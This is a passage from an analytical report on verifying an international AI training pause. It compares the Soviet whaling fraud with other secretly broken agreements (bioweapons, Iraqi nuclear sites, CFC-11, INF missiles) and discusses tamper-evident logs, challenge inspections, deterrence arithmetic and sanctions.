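Hashes can make a deletion visible. The data center would calculate the hash of each new log entry from the entry and the previous hash. If someone later altered or removed an entry, the hashes after it would no longer match. The verifying body and the other governments would receive the latest hash every day, so the owner could not rewrite the whole chain without their noticing.

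This method shows that a record has changed, but it cannot restore the original. Owners would therefore have to keep the full records, and an agreement could treat an unexplained loss as a violation. Keeping a second copy in a building that both sides guard would protect against fires and destruction disguised as an accident. An encrypted copy stored abroad would be more likely to survive a change of government, but the owner might fear that someone would eventually break the encryption.

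Storing the most important records would be affordable. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 1,000 saved copies from its training would fill ten 20-terabyte hard drives. Saving everything needed to repeat the training would take several times more space. The agreement should require owners to keep these records for as long as it lasts, because investigators may not learn of a violation until years later.

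A complete log would also make reporting safer. Tormosov had to smuggle tens of thousands of pages out of a laboratory and hide them. An AI researcher could tell inspectors which log entry to examine without taking any files. The inspectors could demand the original and check it against a hash they already held. The employer would have less reason to accuse the researcher of leaking secrets, and the inspectors would not have to rely on one person's word.

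## How verification performed in other secretly broken agreements

The whaling fraud went unproven for 45 years under a treaty with weak inspection. Other agreements had either no inspection or much better inspection, and their records help show whether the whaling case was typical.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union dropped both when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

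In late 1971, shortly before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its own biological weapons program. The program grew to 40 or 50 facilities, some of them run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organization. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The convention required no reports on biology, unlike the whaling agreement, under which Soviet officials had to falsify reports every season.

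The United States had ended its own program in 1969, but for a time afterwards American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the program was secretly continuing. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat. It was still reckless, because a government that believes its rival is cheating has an excuse to cheat too.

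### What the Sverdlovsk outbreak revealed

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States, and several American scientists who heard them thought it plausible but wanted more evidence.

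Some of those scientists reached the city in 1992 and published their findings two years later. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, pieced together the cases from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with families, and a list that the government had used to pay compensation. They then worked out where and when people had breathed in the spores:

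1. They mapped 66 patients, including some survivors, at their probable daytime locations in the first week of April. Sixty fell within a narrow zone about 4 km long, which ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city.
2. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the zone. The classes began on Monday, 2 April.
3. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the zone for most of that day. It came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of April.
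4. Sheep and cattle died in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 km from the laboratory.

Bad meat would not have made people ill along the path of one day's wind. The study proved that the spores came from the laboratory, but did not establish what the laboratory was doing with them. The laboratory's officials said they had been developing a vaccine. A former deputy head of Biopreparat later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

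In late 1991 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, told Aleksey Yablokov, his adviser on ecology and health, to find the cause. Two years later, Yablokov disclosed the whaling fraud.

### Defectors and the 1992 admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed that the Soviet Union was running a large weapons program behind civilian institutes, which the outbreak could not have shown. Britain and the United States protested privately in March 1990. According to Leitenberg, their leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

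Under American pressure, Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had run until March of that year. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, defected that autumn, according to a timeline by CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland. Russia agreed in September to open its military biological facilities, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

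The admission did not last either. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reports that under Vladimir Putin, senior officials went back to calling the program purely defensive. The Soviet documents on the offensive program remain classified, and most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in its civilian branch. The corrected whaling figures are much better supported because people such as Tormosov kept the original records.

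### Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites

Iraq was inspected far more. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. Thorne (1992) recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared facilities occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was working on nuclear weapons in other buildings there. A former safeguards official quoted in a training history by PNNL, an American national laboratory, said that every part of the weapons program had begun at Tuwaitha.

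The program came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to open its nuclear sites. In its first declaration, Iraq denied having any material usable in weapons. At a site called Tarmiya, inspectors noticed a huge electrical supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said it made transformers there, which would not have needed so much power. The site's real purpose was to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after World War II.

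Intelligence agencies supplied photographs of the Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. Guards kept inspectors out of a military camp for three days while the equipment was removed. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp, where two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. In July, Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

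Even inspectors with these exceptional powers missed a lot. Iraq released much more information about its centrifuges and weapon design after Hussein Kamel, a senior general, left the country in August 1995, according to IAEA text reproduced by FAS.

### Stronger powers after 1991

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists Iran, Libya and Syria as states that, like Iraq, built secret nuclear facilities without ordinary safeguards revealing them. The negotiators of those safeguards had assumed that most states could not build secret plants and that intelligence agencies would find any that were built. They also thought governments would refuse broader inspections.

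The IAEA had the right to demand special inspections beyond the declared sites, but has used it only in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, thinks the agency has in practice forfeited this right, because each demand risks a diplomatic crisis.

After Iraq, the IAEA began testing dust and other samples for traces of nuclear material. It also drew up the Additional Protocol, a model agreement published in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear industry, including factories that make equipment but handle no uranium. Inspectors can visit a much wider range of places at 24 hours' notice and take samples almost anywhere, although a state that cannot admit them may offer a nearby location. Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for deciding where to look.

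Each state had to accept the protocol separately, so the reform spread slowly. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA. Even where the protocol is in force, the IAEA may not reach a conclusion quickly. In 2024, 137 states had both full safeguards and the protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them and was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared activity in 61, according to figures reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025).

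### Banned CFC-11 in the air

The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, by 2010. Manufacturers had used it to make insulating foam, and old foam still leaks it. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, so emissions should have declined gradually.

Scientists can check this without visiting a factory, because CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and spreads around the world:

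emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the upper atmosphere

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues used measurements from remote stations to show that the concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, after which the decline slowed by about half. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter. Changes in high-altitude winds could have explained up to half of this apparent increase. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres also grew, which pointed to a source in the north.

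In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the global rise in emissions to its source. They combined frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with weather models that showed where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the source of the rest, and many regions have no station close enough to detect such emissions.

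Investigators from an environmental group also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. By 2019 annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes, to roughly their earlier level, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), by Sunyoung Park and colleagues. Enforcement by the Chinese government probably helped.

This case had the fastest recovery of those covered here, but it was also the least like whaling. There is no public evidence that China's government ordered the production, and the government could stop the violation without admitting to deceit of its own.

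### Inspectors at missile factory gates

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each stationed up to 30 inspectors outside a missile plant in the other country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

The Votkinsk plant was difficult to monitor because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar from outside. American inspectors therefore checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and X-rayed some of the loads. They did not need to enter the plant or learn how the Russians built their missiles. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, although Americans stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty until 2009.

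Inspectors at a factory gate can check only what leaves through it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The missile's developer was not the company whose factory gate American inspectors had monitored under the treaty. American officials later said Russia had disguised the tests by firing the missile first over a long distance from a fixed launcher and then over a short distance from a mobile one. Each kind of test could have been lawful by itself. Russia denied violating the treaty, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

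American intelligence agencies detected these tests after the inspectors had left. The first took place around 2008, six years before the public accusation. Baker tentatively calls American monitoring adequate but says the timing is ambiguous. Negotiators later left permanent gate monitoring out of New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

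### Three inspections or seven

Before anyone could monitor nuclear tests worldwide, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many on-site inspections to allow under a complete ban on testing. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert.

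Science could not settle the matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose instrument readings could not explain 50 tremors in a year, and inspectors chose at random which of the sites to visit.

| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections reach at least one | Chance that 7 inspections reach at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

A government that feared even a single test would find both numbers far too low. One that worried only about a long series of tests might accept three, since a cheater would have a 50% chance of being caught each year. In practice, inspectors would have improved those odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but each visit would also have given them a chance to spy.

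Opponents of a ban argued that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was a real possibility, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents assumed the most favorable conditions for the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the work secret. The treaty signed later that year left underground tests legal.

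The parties to an AI agreement would also have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must catch, and with what probability. Daley warns of a cycle in which a government worried about spying restricts access, the restrictions create doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand more access. If the parties agree on the acceptable risk before they negotiate the number of visits, either side will find it harder to keep raising its demands.

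### Monitoring nuclear tests today

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network has about 300 stations that detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, or collect radioactive particles. Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when the waves reached different stations. The treaty was not yet in force in 2025, according to CTBTO (2026), but the network already operates because countries can host stations before the treaty takes effect.

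The network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. This is good evidence that it works, although North Korea announced the tests and was not trying to hide them.

In February 2026 the United States revived the old argument about muffled explosions by accusing China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using a cavity to hide it. China denied this. The CTBTO said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, but that it can reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A much smaller test could therefore have gone undetected. Such a test would still violate a ban on all explosions, though it would be less useful to the country conducting it than a full-scale test.

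### How whaling compares

| Agreement | What was checked | Who checked | How the violation came to light | Detection lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention | Catches | The whalers' own governments; foreign observers from 1972 | A Russian official disclosed it after the Soviet Union broke up | 45 years | Most cheating had stopped in 1972, after severe damage to whale populations |
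| Biological weapons | Nothing | Nobody | Defectors, then a president's admission | 17 years | Russia opened civilian sites but not three military laboratories |
| Nuclear safeguards in Iraq | Declared material and sites | IAEA | Inspections after a lost war | About 9 years | Inspectors dismantled the program, and the IAEA gained new powers |
| CFC-11 | Reported production; the air | Governments; independent scientists | Air measurements | About 5 years | Emissions returned to roughly their earlier level |
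| Intermediate-range missiles | Declared sites, factory gates and missile tests | The two parties | American intelligence | About 6 years | The United States withdrew |
| Nuclear tests | Shock waves, sound and particles | International network and national agencies | No confirmed violation | Hours for North Korea's tests | Testing is now rare |

The lag for Iraq runs from the start of its secret enrichment program in the early 1980s. The lag for missiles ends with an accusation that Russia still disputes.

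Whaling violations took by far the longest to discover, but verification failed there for a more common reason. In both whaling and Iraq, inspectors depended on what the cheating government chose to show them. Violations of the CFC and missile agreements were discovered sooner because outsiders could observe something the violator did not control. Six cases are too few to calculate how much difference this makes, and the agreements differed in many other ways.

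### Baker's finding and events since

Baker reviewed the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement: safeguards with the Additional Protocol, inspections under three American–Russian arms treaties, and the test monitoring network. As of 2023, these systems had "zero known major failures". The known failures were all in weaker, earlier systems.

The finding is encouraging, but cheaters had rarely tested these systems. Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while the protocol applied. Iran was the only state known to have pursued a weapons program under the protocol, and inspectors detected some undeclared activity there. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that misses half of all violations still has an even chance of catching a single violation.

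Since then, inspectors have lost most of their access to Iran. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran suspended cooperation.

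The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that, just before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains about ten times the 25 kg of uranium-235 the agency treats as enough for one bomb. A year later, the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. According to another report, IAEA (2026), the agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, and it told Iran in July 2025 that a check was already overdue.

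In November 2026 inspectors had still not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

The inspection methods did not fail in Iran as they had in Iraq, because the IAEA knew what it could not see and said so. Baker's finding therefore still holds in its narrow sense. But a system that detects nearly everything when inspectors have access is of limited use if a government or a war can end that access.

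The American–Russian system weakened in a similar way. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement could prepare for interruptions by keeping cameras running and seals in place when inspectors leave, and by requiring a full recount of the chips when they return.

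### Violations nobody has found

A record of known violations overstates how often inspectors succeed, because it leaves out the violations that stayed secret. If ten governments cheat, inspectors catch three and the other seven stay secret, the public record will show only three violations, all of them caught. A review of nuclear safeguards in 1990 would have found no known secret program that had got far, even though Iraq's was well advanced.

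How violations come to light also affects which ones historians can study. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and secretly dismantled them, after deciding that openness was in its interest. Libya gave up its program in 2003 after watching the invasion of Iraq. Western agencies had good information about Libya's suppliers, but Kelley says everyone was surprised to discover that Libya also had instructions for building a bomb. A government that stays in power, wins its wars and keeps its scientists at home may never appear in a list of known violators.

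In Iran, as in whaling, the violator's own records revealed more than inspectors had been able to establish. In 2015 the IAEA judged that Iran's weapons work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant technical skills. Israeli agents later seized an Iranian archive. According to FDD (2019), a think tank that advocates pressure on Iran, the archive indicated that by 2003 Iran had designed a weapon and planned to make five warheads.

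The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because it mostly covers broken agreements, which researchers write about more than agreements that members keep.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain hidden. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which usually require others to know about the weapons, and new leaders often reveal old secrets. The first reason does not apply to whaling, or to an AI model that a government uses only in secret.

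The parties can partly solve this problem by staging violations. If a trusted team hides training runs in a real data center without telling the inspectors where or when, the parties can count how many runs the inspectors miss as well as how many they find. Daley proposes such tests, with independent repetition and published ranges of uncertainty. The tests still cannot show how well inspectors would do against a method the testers never thought of.

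### Which cases most resemble AI chips

Chips most resemble nuclear material and missiles, which inspectors can also count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are hard to copy. Gate monitoring would suit chip factories even better than it suited missile plants, because a second advanced chip factory would be hard to build in secret.

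Like Iraq's secret enrichment plants, secret data centers can sit next to permitted facilities and need a lot of electricity. Heavy electricity use exposed the Iraqi plant at Tarmiya. But uranium emits radiation and leaves particles that inspectors may find long after a cleanup. Chips leave no comparable trace of past calculations once someone erases the data. A secret data center also releases nothing like CFC-11 that distant sensors could measure.

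Monitoring how chips are used is closer to monitoring biotechnology. Daley places AI computing between missile silos, which are easy to identify from above, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A data center can likewise switch between lawful and forbidden work. A trained model is also like a bacterial culture, because one small hidden copy is enough to produce many more.

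*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a broader objection to the nuclear comparison. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will be harmful. This objection matters most for agreements that limit what models can do, and much less for a training pause that limits computing.

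Baker is cautiously optimistic that governments could reduce the problems of verifying large training runs to ones that nuclear agreements have overcome. That would require secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, limited inspection system that members could quickly strengthen. Nuclear agreements are a less promising model for detecting violations quickly. Except for nuclear tests, the fastest detection in the table took about five years, while a forbidden training run might take three months.

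## Acting on suspicion and deterring violations

Inspection deters cheating only if someone acts on the findings. Whalers and scientists from several countries suspected the Soviet fleets of cheating decades before Yablokov's disclosure, but no government raised a formal objection at the IWC.

### Who suspected the Soviet fleets

In the mid-1950s H. K. Salvesen, a prominent British whaler, tried to organize a boycott of an IWC meeting in Moscow over Soviet cheating, but he could not persuade the others. Ivashchenko and Clapham point out that the Soviet Union was hiding fairly few whales then, so some of the distrust may have been ideological. Salvesen was right about the cheating, but he could not have shown that it was doing much damage, because most of the damage came later.

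By 1959 the suspicion had reached Japan. The whale scientist Masaharu Nishiwaki mentioned an opinion that it was better to catch as many whales as possible than to leave them to unregulated Soviet fleets. He disagreed because he thought the Soviet Union would not destroy the whales its own industry depended on, but Soviet planners had less foresight than he assumed. The opinion he rejected is also worrying, because by its logic a rumor about one country's cheating justified overhunting by everyone else.

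The Norwegian accusations of 1960 came from whaling companies and officials who were discussing terms for rejoining the convention. In the following years, scientists noticed strange catch figures, misreported whale tags and unexplained humpback deaths. Many people therefore believed the Soviet fleets were cheating, but apparently nobody guessed how much.

### Why nobody made a formal accusation

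The Norwegians kept their accusation out of IWC meetings because they feared the Soviet Union would withdraw from every agreement. They were trying to settle national shares of the catch at the time, and a deal without the Soviet fleets would have been worth little. The danger may have been smaller than it seemed, because the Soviet Union benefited from the limits on its competitors and would have put those limits at risk by leaving.

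The rules did not help accusers either. Governments reported only their own violations, and whaling countries resisted any change that would have let governments report violations they had seen others commit. The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey writes in *Cheaters Sometimes Prosper* (2010) that the IWC struggled with members' violations for its first 25 years. Enforcement was still up to each member in 2013, according to Alexander's *The International Whaling Convention (IWC) and Legal Issues Related to Aboriginal Rights* (2013). The IWC's list of infractions for the 2011 season consisted of one bowhead calf killed in the United States and 21 minke whales in South Korea.

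Some governments also had their own violations to hide. Norwegian whalers suspected the Japanese fleets of taking undersized whales. Later Japanese accounts, which Ivashchenko and Clapham cite, describe catcher boats that killed several whales and delivered only the largest, because large whales earned bigger bonuses. By one estimate, this hid several hundred whales per fleet. Such a country had good reason to oppose a procedure for accusing others, although no known document shows that anyone kept quiet for this reason. The evidence is also mainly about Japan rather than the British and Norwegian whalers who complained the most.

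### The evidence against Onassis's fleet

Whalers did build a case against one offender. From 1950 to 1956, the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis owned a fleet led by the factory ship *Olympic Challenger*. The fleet sailed under the flags of Panama and Honduras with about 600 German crew members. In five seasons it processed about 22,000 whales from the Antarctic and the waters off Peru, many of which the crew had killed in breach of the whaling rules.

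Ivashchenko and Clapham call this pirate whaling because the fleet operated outside the IWC, but its legal position was less clear than that. Panama had told the United States in 1948 that it accepted the convention, but did not ratify it until December 1953.

The first reports of violations achieved nothing. Two German government biologists sailed with the fleet, one in each of its first two seasons, and both reported numerous offenses to the authorities at home. The West German government responded by sending no more biologists. It did not want to give the fleet scientific respectability, and it wanted to keep Allied goodwill in case Germany resumed whaling.

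Norwegian whaling companies were losing business to Onassis, and their association sent a consultant to Hamburg. The company that had managed his fleet for three seasons had just lost the contract there and was willing to help. A group of senior crew members sold the Norwegians 19 reels of microfilmed records for 100,000 marks. Lower-ranking crew members accepted less than 10,000 marks for photographs and sworn statements, and agreed to let the association publish their names.

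The Japanese delegation presented documents about the illegal catches to the IWC, and a Norwegian whaling journal printed evidence in Norwegian and English (*"Olympic Challenger's" fangst og bestemmelsene i Den Internasjonale Hvalfangstkonvensjon* (1956)). The Norwegian companies also used the evidence to have cargoes of the fleet's whale oil seized in Hamburg and Rotterdam. Onassis retaliated by having a Norwegian factory ship seized. By the time the two sides settled, he had sold his fleet to Japan.

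Peru used force against the same fleet in November 1954, but to defend the 200-mile zone it claimed off its coast, not to enforce the whaling convention. *PERU SHIPS, PLANES ATTACK WHALERS, SEIZE 4 VESSELS*, a press report from the time, describes a plane firing on the factory ship. American agents may have encouraged the attack because Onassis had signed a contract that threatened American oil companies in Saudi Arabia.

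The Norwegians' methods would not have worked well against the Soviet Union. The Norwegians found disgruntled Germans in Hamburg, but Soviet sailors went ashore in supervised groups. A court could seize a private owner's oil without causing an international crisis, and Onassis, unlike the Soviet Union, could not leave the IWC. Under an AI pause, governments would probably find it similarly easy to act against a private company that broke the rules in a country willing to enforce them. Acting against a violation by one of the governments that the agreement depends on would be harder.

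### What American trade threats achieved

The United States later tried to enforce whaling limits through trade. Under the Pelly Amendment, the Secretary of Commerce can certify that a country is undermining a conservation agreement, and the president may then ban imports from it. Until 1992 the ban could cover only fish and wildlife products. A second law, the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, required the government to cut any certified country's fishing allowance in American waters by at least half.

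| Country and period | Conduct | American response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Japan, 1973–74 | Killed 7,713 minke whales, against a limit of 5,000 | Certified both | No import ban |
| Japan, 1984–85 | Planned to kill up to 3,027 minke whales | Agreed not to certify Japan | Japan stayed within the 1,941 that Washington would accept |
| Soviet Union, 1984–85 | Killed more than 1,941 minke whales | Certified it and halved its fishing allowance | Soviet whaling ended in 1987 |
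| Japan, late 1980s | Killed whales under research permits | Certified it and halved an allowance of zero | Research whaling continued |
| Iceland, 2004 and 2011 | Whaling that the United States said undermined the convention | Certified it and applied diplomatic pressure | No fin whales caught in the season after the 2011 certification, but Iceland did not give up commercial whaling |

Japan's conduct in the mid-1980s is the best evidence that the threats worked. In April 1985 it agreed to withdraw its objection to the moratorium, provided that American courts allowed the US government to keep its side of the bargain. Conservation groups had sued to force the secretary to certify Japan. The Supreme Court ruled in June 1986 that he did not have to, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Japan Whaling Ass'n v. American Cetacean Soc'y* (1986). But Japan began killing whales under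 research permits the next year, so the threat changed the legal basis of its whaling more than its determination to continue.

By then the United States had also lost its leverage. The legal scholar Kazuo Sumi called the next fishing sanction "purely symbolic" because Japan no longer had any quota in American waters to lose (Sumi).

The Soviet Union had less to lose from the start. Reagan (1985), in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the Whaling Activities*, explained why he halved the Soviet fishing allowance but had not banned imports of Soviet fish. He wrote that the Soviets could easily sell products such as king crab elsewhere, while American fishermen could lose over $12 million and a joint venture with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union stopped whaling two years later, but the moratorium and the cost of running an old fleet explain that at least as well as the sanction.

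A threat of future losses has little effect on someone who plans to leave the business. Environmental Law Reporter (2011) mentions a report that the Soviet Union and Japan had decided it made more economic sense to hunt minke whales to extinction and then convert their ships than to keep whaling at low catch levels.

Alexander describes the Pelly Amendment's history as one of certifications without sanctions. All the cases in the table also concerned whaling that governments carried out openly, mostly after lawful objections or under permits, so they don't show whether a trade threat would deter secret cheating.

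### A simple model of deterrence

A French tuna captain arrested for illegal fishing compared it to driving: "If I know there are no police, I'm going to speed." A simple model makes the same point in numbers. Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats and nobody catches it, and loses *C* if someone does. It gains nothing by complying. If *p* is the chance of being caught, then:

average result of cheating = (1 − p) × G − p × C

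Cheating is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which happens when *p* is below G ÷ (G + C). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the threshold is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

The chance of being caught also depends on how long the cheating lasts. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching it each year, the chance that they catch it within *n* years is 1 − 0.9^n.

| Length of the secret project | Chance of being caught at 10% a year | Yearly chance needed to reach 25% |
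|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6% | 68% |
| 1 year | 10% | 25% |
| 2 years | 19% | 13% |
| 5 years | 41% | 6% |
| 30 years | 96% | 1% |

A verification system that would almost certainly catch a thirty-year whaling fraud could therefore fail to deter a two-year AI project. To deter a three-month training run, inspectors would need a 68% yearly chance of catching it. They would have more time if they also looked for preparations, such as acquiring chips and hiding a building.

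The Soviet fraud went unproven for 45 years. If the chance of proof had been 10% each year, the probability of the fraud going unproven that long would have been below 1%, so the real yearly chance was almost certainly much lower.

The model assumes that the chance of detection is the same every year and independent from year to year. In practice, if inspectors miss a hiding place once, they may miss it every time, so a long secret project could be less likely to be caught than the table suggests. The model also assumes that the government knows the odds and cares only about the average result. A cautious leader might be deterred by a lower risk of detection than the model predicts, while a leader who believed the inspectors were incompetent might cheat despite a higher one.

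A violator faces a penalty only if someone notices the violation, proves it and then acts on it. If the chances of these steps are 60%, 50% and one in three, the chance of a penalty is only 10%. In whaling, people noticed fairly early, but nobody obtained proof or was prepared to act without it. Better sensors would have raised only the chance of noticing.

The calculation also assumes that a government loses its gain once it is caught. A government that had already copied its forbidden AI model might keep that gain. If it keeps all of it, cheating is worthwhile while *p* is below G ÷ C, so the chance of detection needed to deter it in the example rises from 25% to 33%. If the gain is larger than the penalty, even certain detection would not deter it. This is why Daley writes that detecting a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

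### Challenge inspections and standards of evidence

A challenge inspection lets one party demand a prompt visit to a site where it suspects a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found such inspections in six of them.

The right to demand an inspection can fall out of use because each demand amounts to an accusation, as has largely happened with the IAEA's right to special inspections. The parties to an AI agreement could make demands less insulting by giving each side a fixed number a year and expecting it to use them all. The verification body's staff could also open an inquiry whenever evidence reached an agreed level, so that no government would have to make the accusation. A similar arrangement might have helped the Norwegians in 1960.

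The agreement would also need a deadline for admitting inspectors and a rule that refusing them is itself a violation. Otherwise the host could set new conditions each year, as the Soviet Union did with whaling observers.

Daley wants the parties to decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. The following calculation shows why different responses need different amounts of evidence. Suppose 1 in 100 sites under review is breaking the rules, and each kind of warning sign appears at 90% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones.

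| Independent warning signs | Chance that the site is breaking the rules | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Routine monitoring |
| 1 | 15% | Questions to the owner and a challenge inspection |
| 2 | 77% | Switching off the chips while inspectors investigate |
| 3 | 98% | Penalties |

The numbers are invented, but a single alarm is usually false whenever violations are rare, so it can justify a visit but not a punishment. The signs also have to be independent, so two intelligence agencies repeating the same informant's story count as only one.

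By 1965 several separate signs pointed to the Soviet fleets. Together they would have made a fairly strong case for an inspection, if the IWC had been able to order one.

A government might object that a rival could use challenges to spy on its laboratories or harass innocent companies. Limiting the number of visits and using international inspectors who report only whether they found a violation would reduce this risk. Some risk would remain, because a rival could still learn something from where the inspectors were allowed to go and how long they took.

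Secret intelligence creates a different problem, since an agency may refuse to reveal how it learned about a site. Challenge inspections partly solve this, because the agency only has to give inspectors an address. If they find a large unregistered cluster there, the chips will prove the violation. This works less well for a forbidden run at a registered site, where the owner might delete the data before the inspectors arrive.

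### Sanctions on a government that cheats

Penalties could start small. Daley suggests more intensive inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. The MIRI draft begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and moves to much more severe measures if those fail.

The American trade threats suggest that a sanction works best when the other country would lose something valuable that it cannot easily replace. Advanced chips might meet both conditions, because so few companies can make them. But American export controls have already weakened the threat to cut off China's supply, just as the threat to Japan's fishing quota weakened once Japan had no quota left. An agreement that gave China access to more chips in monitored data centers would also give it more to lose by cheating. Meanwhile, China would have an incentive to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the threat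 each year.

The sanctioning country must also be willing to harm its own economy. Reagan could have banned Soviet fish imports but chose not to, partly to protect American fishermen. Governments enforcing an AI pause would face much stronger pressure from companies that sell AI services or depend on Chinese manufacturing. Automatic penalties would make it harder for them to back down, but a government might avoid declaring a violation at all if the penalty would hurt its own economy, which is roughly how Japan escaped certification in 1985.

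A smaller penalty that started automatically would probably deter more than a severe one that nobody expected. In the model, when the loss from a penalty is 30, raising the chance of a penalty from 10% to 30% makes cheating unattractive. Doubling the loss to 60 while the chance stays at 10% does not, because the chance would still have to exceed 14% to deter cheating.

### Threats to disable data centers

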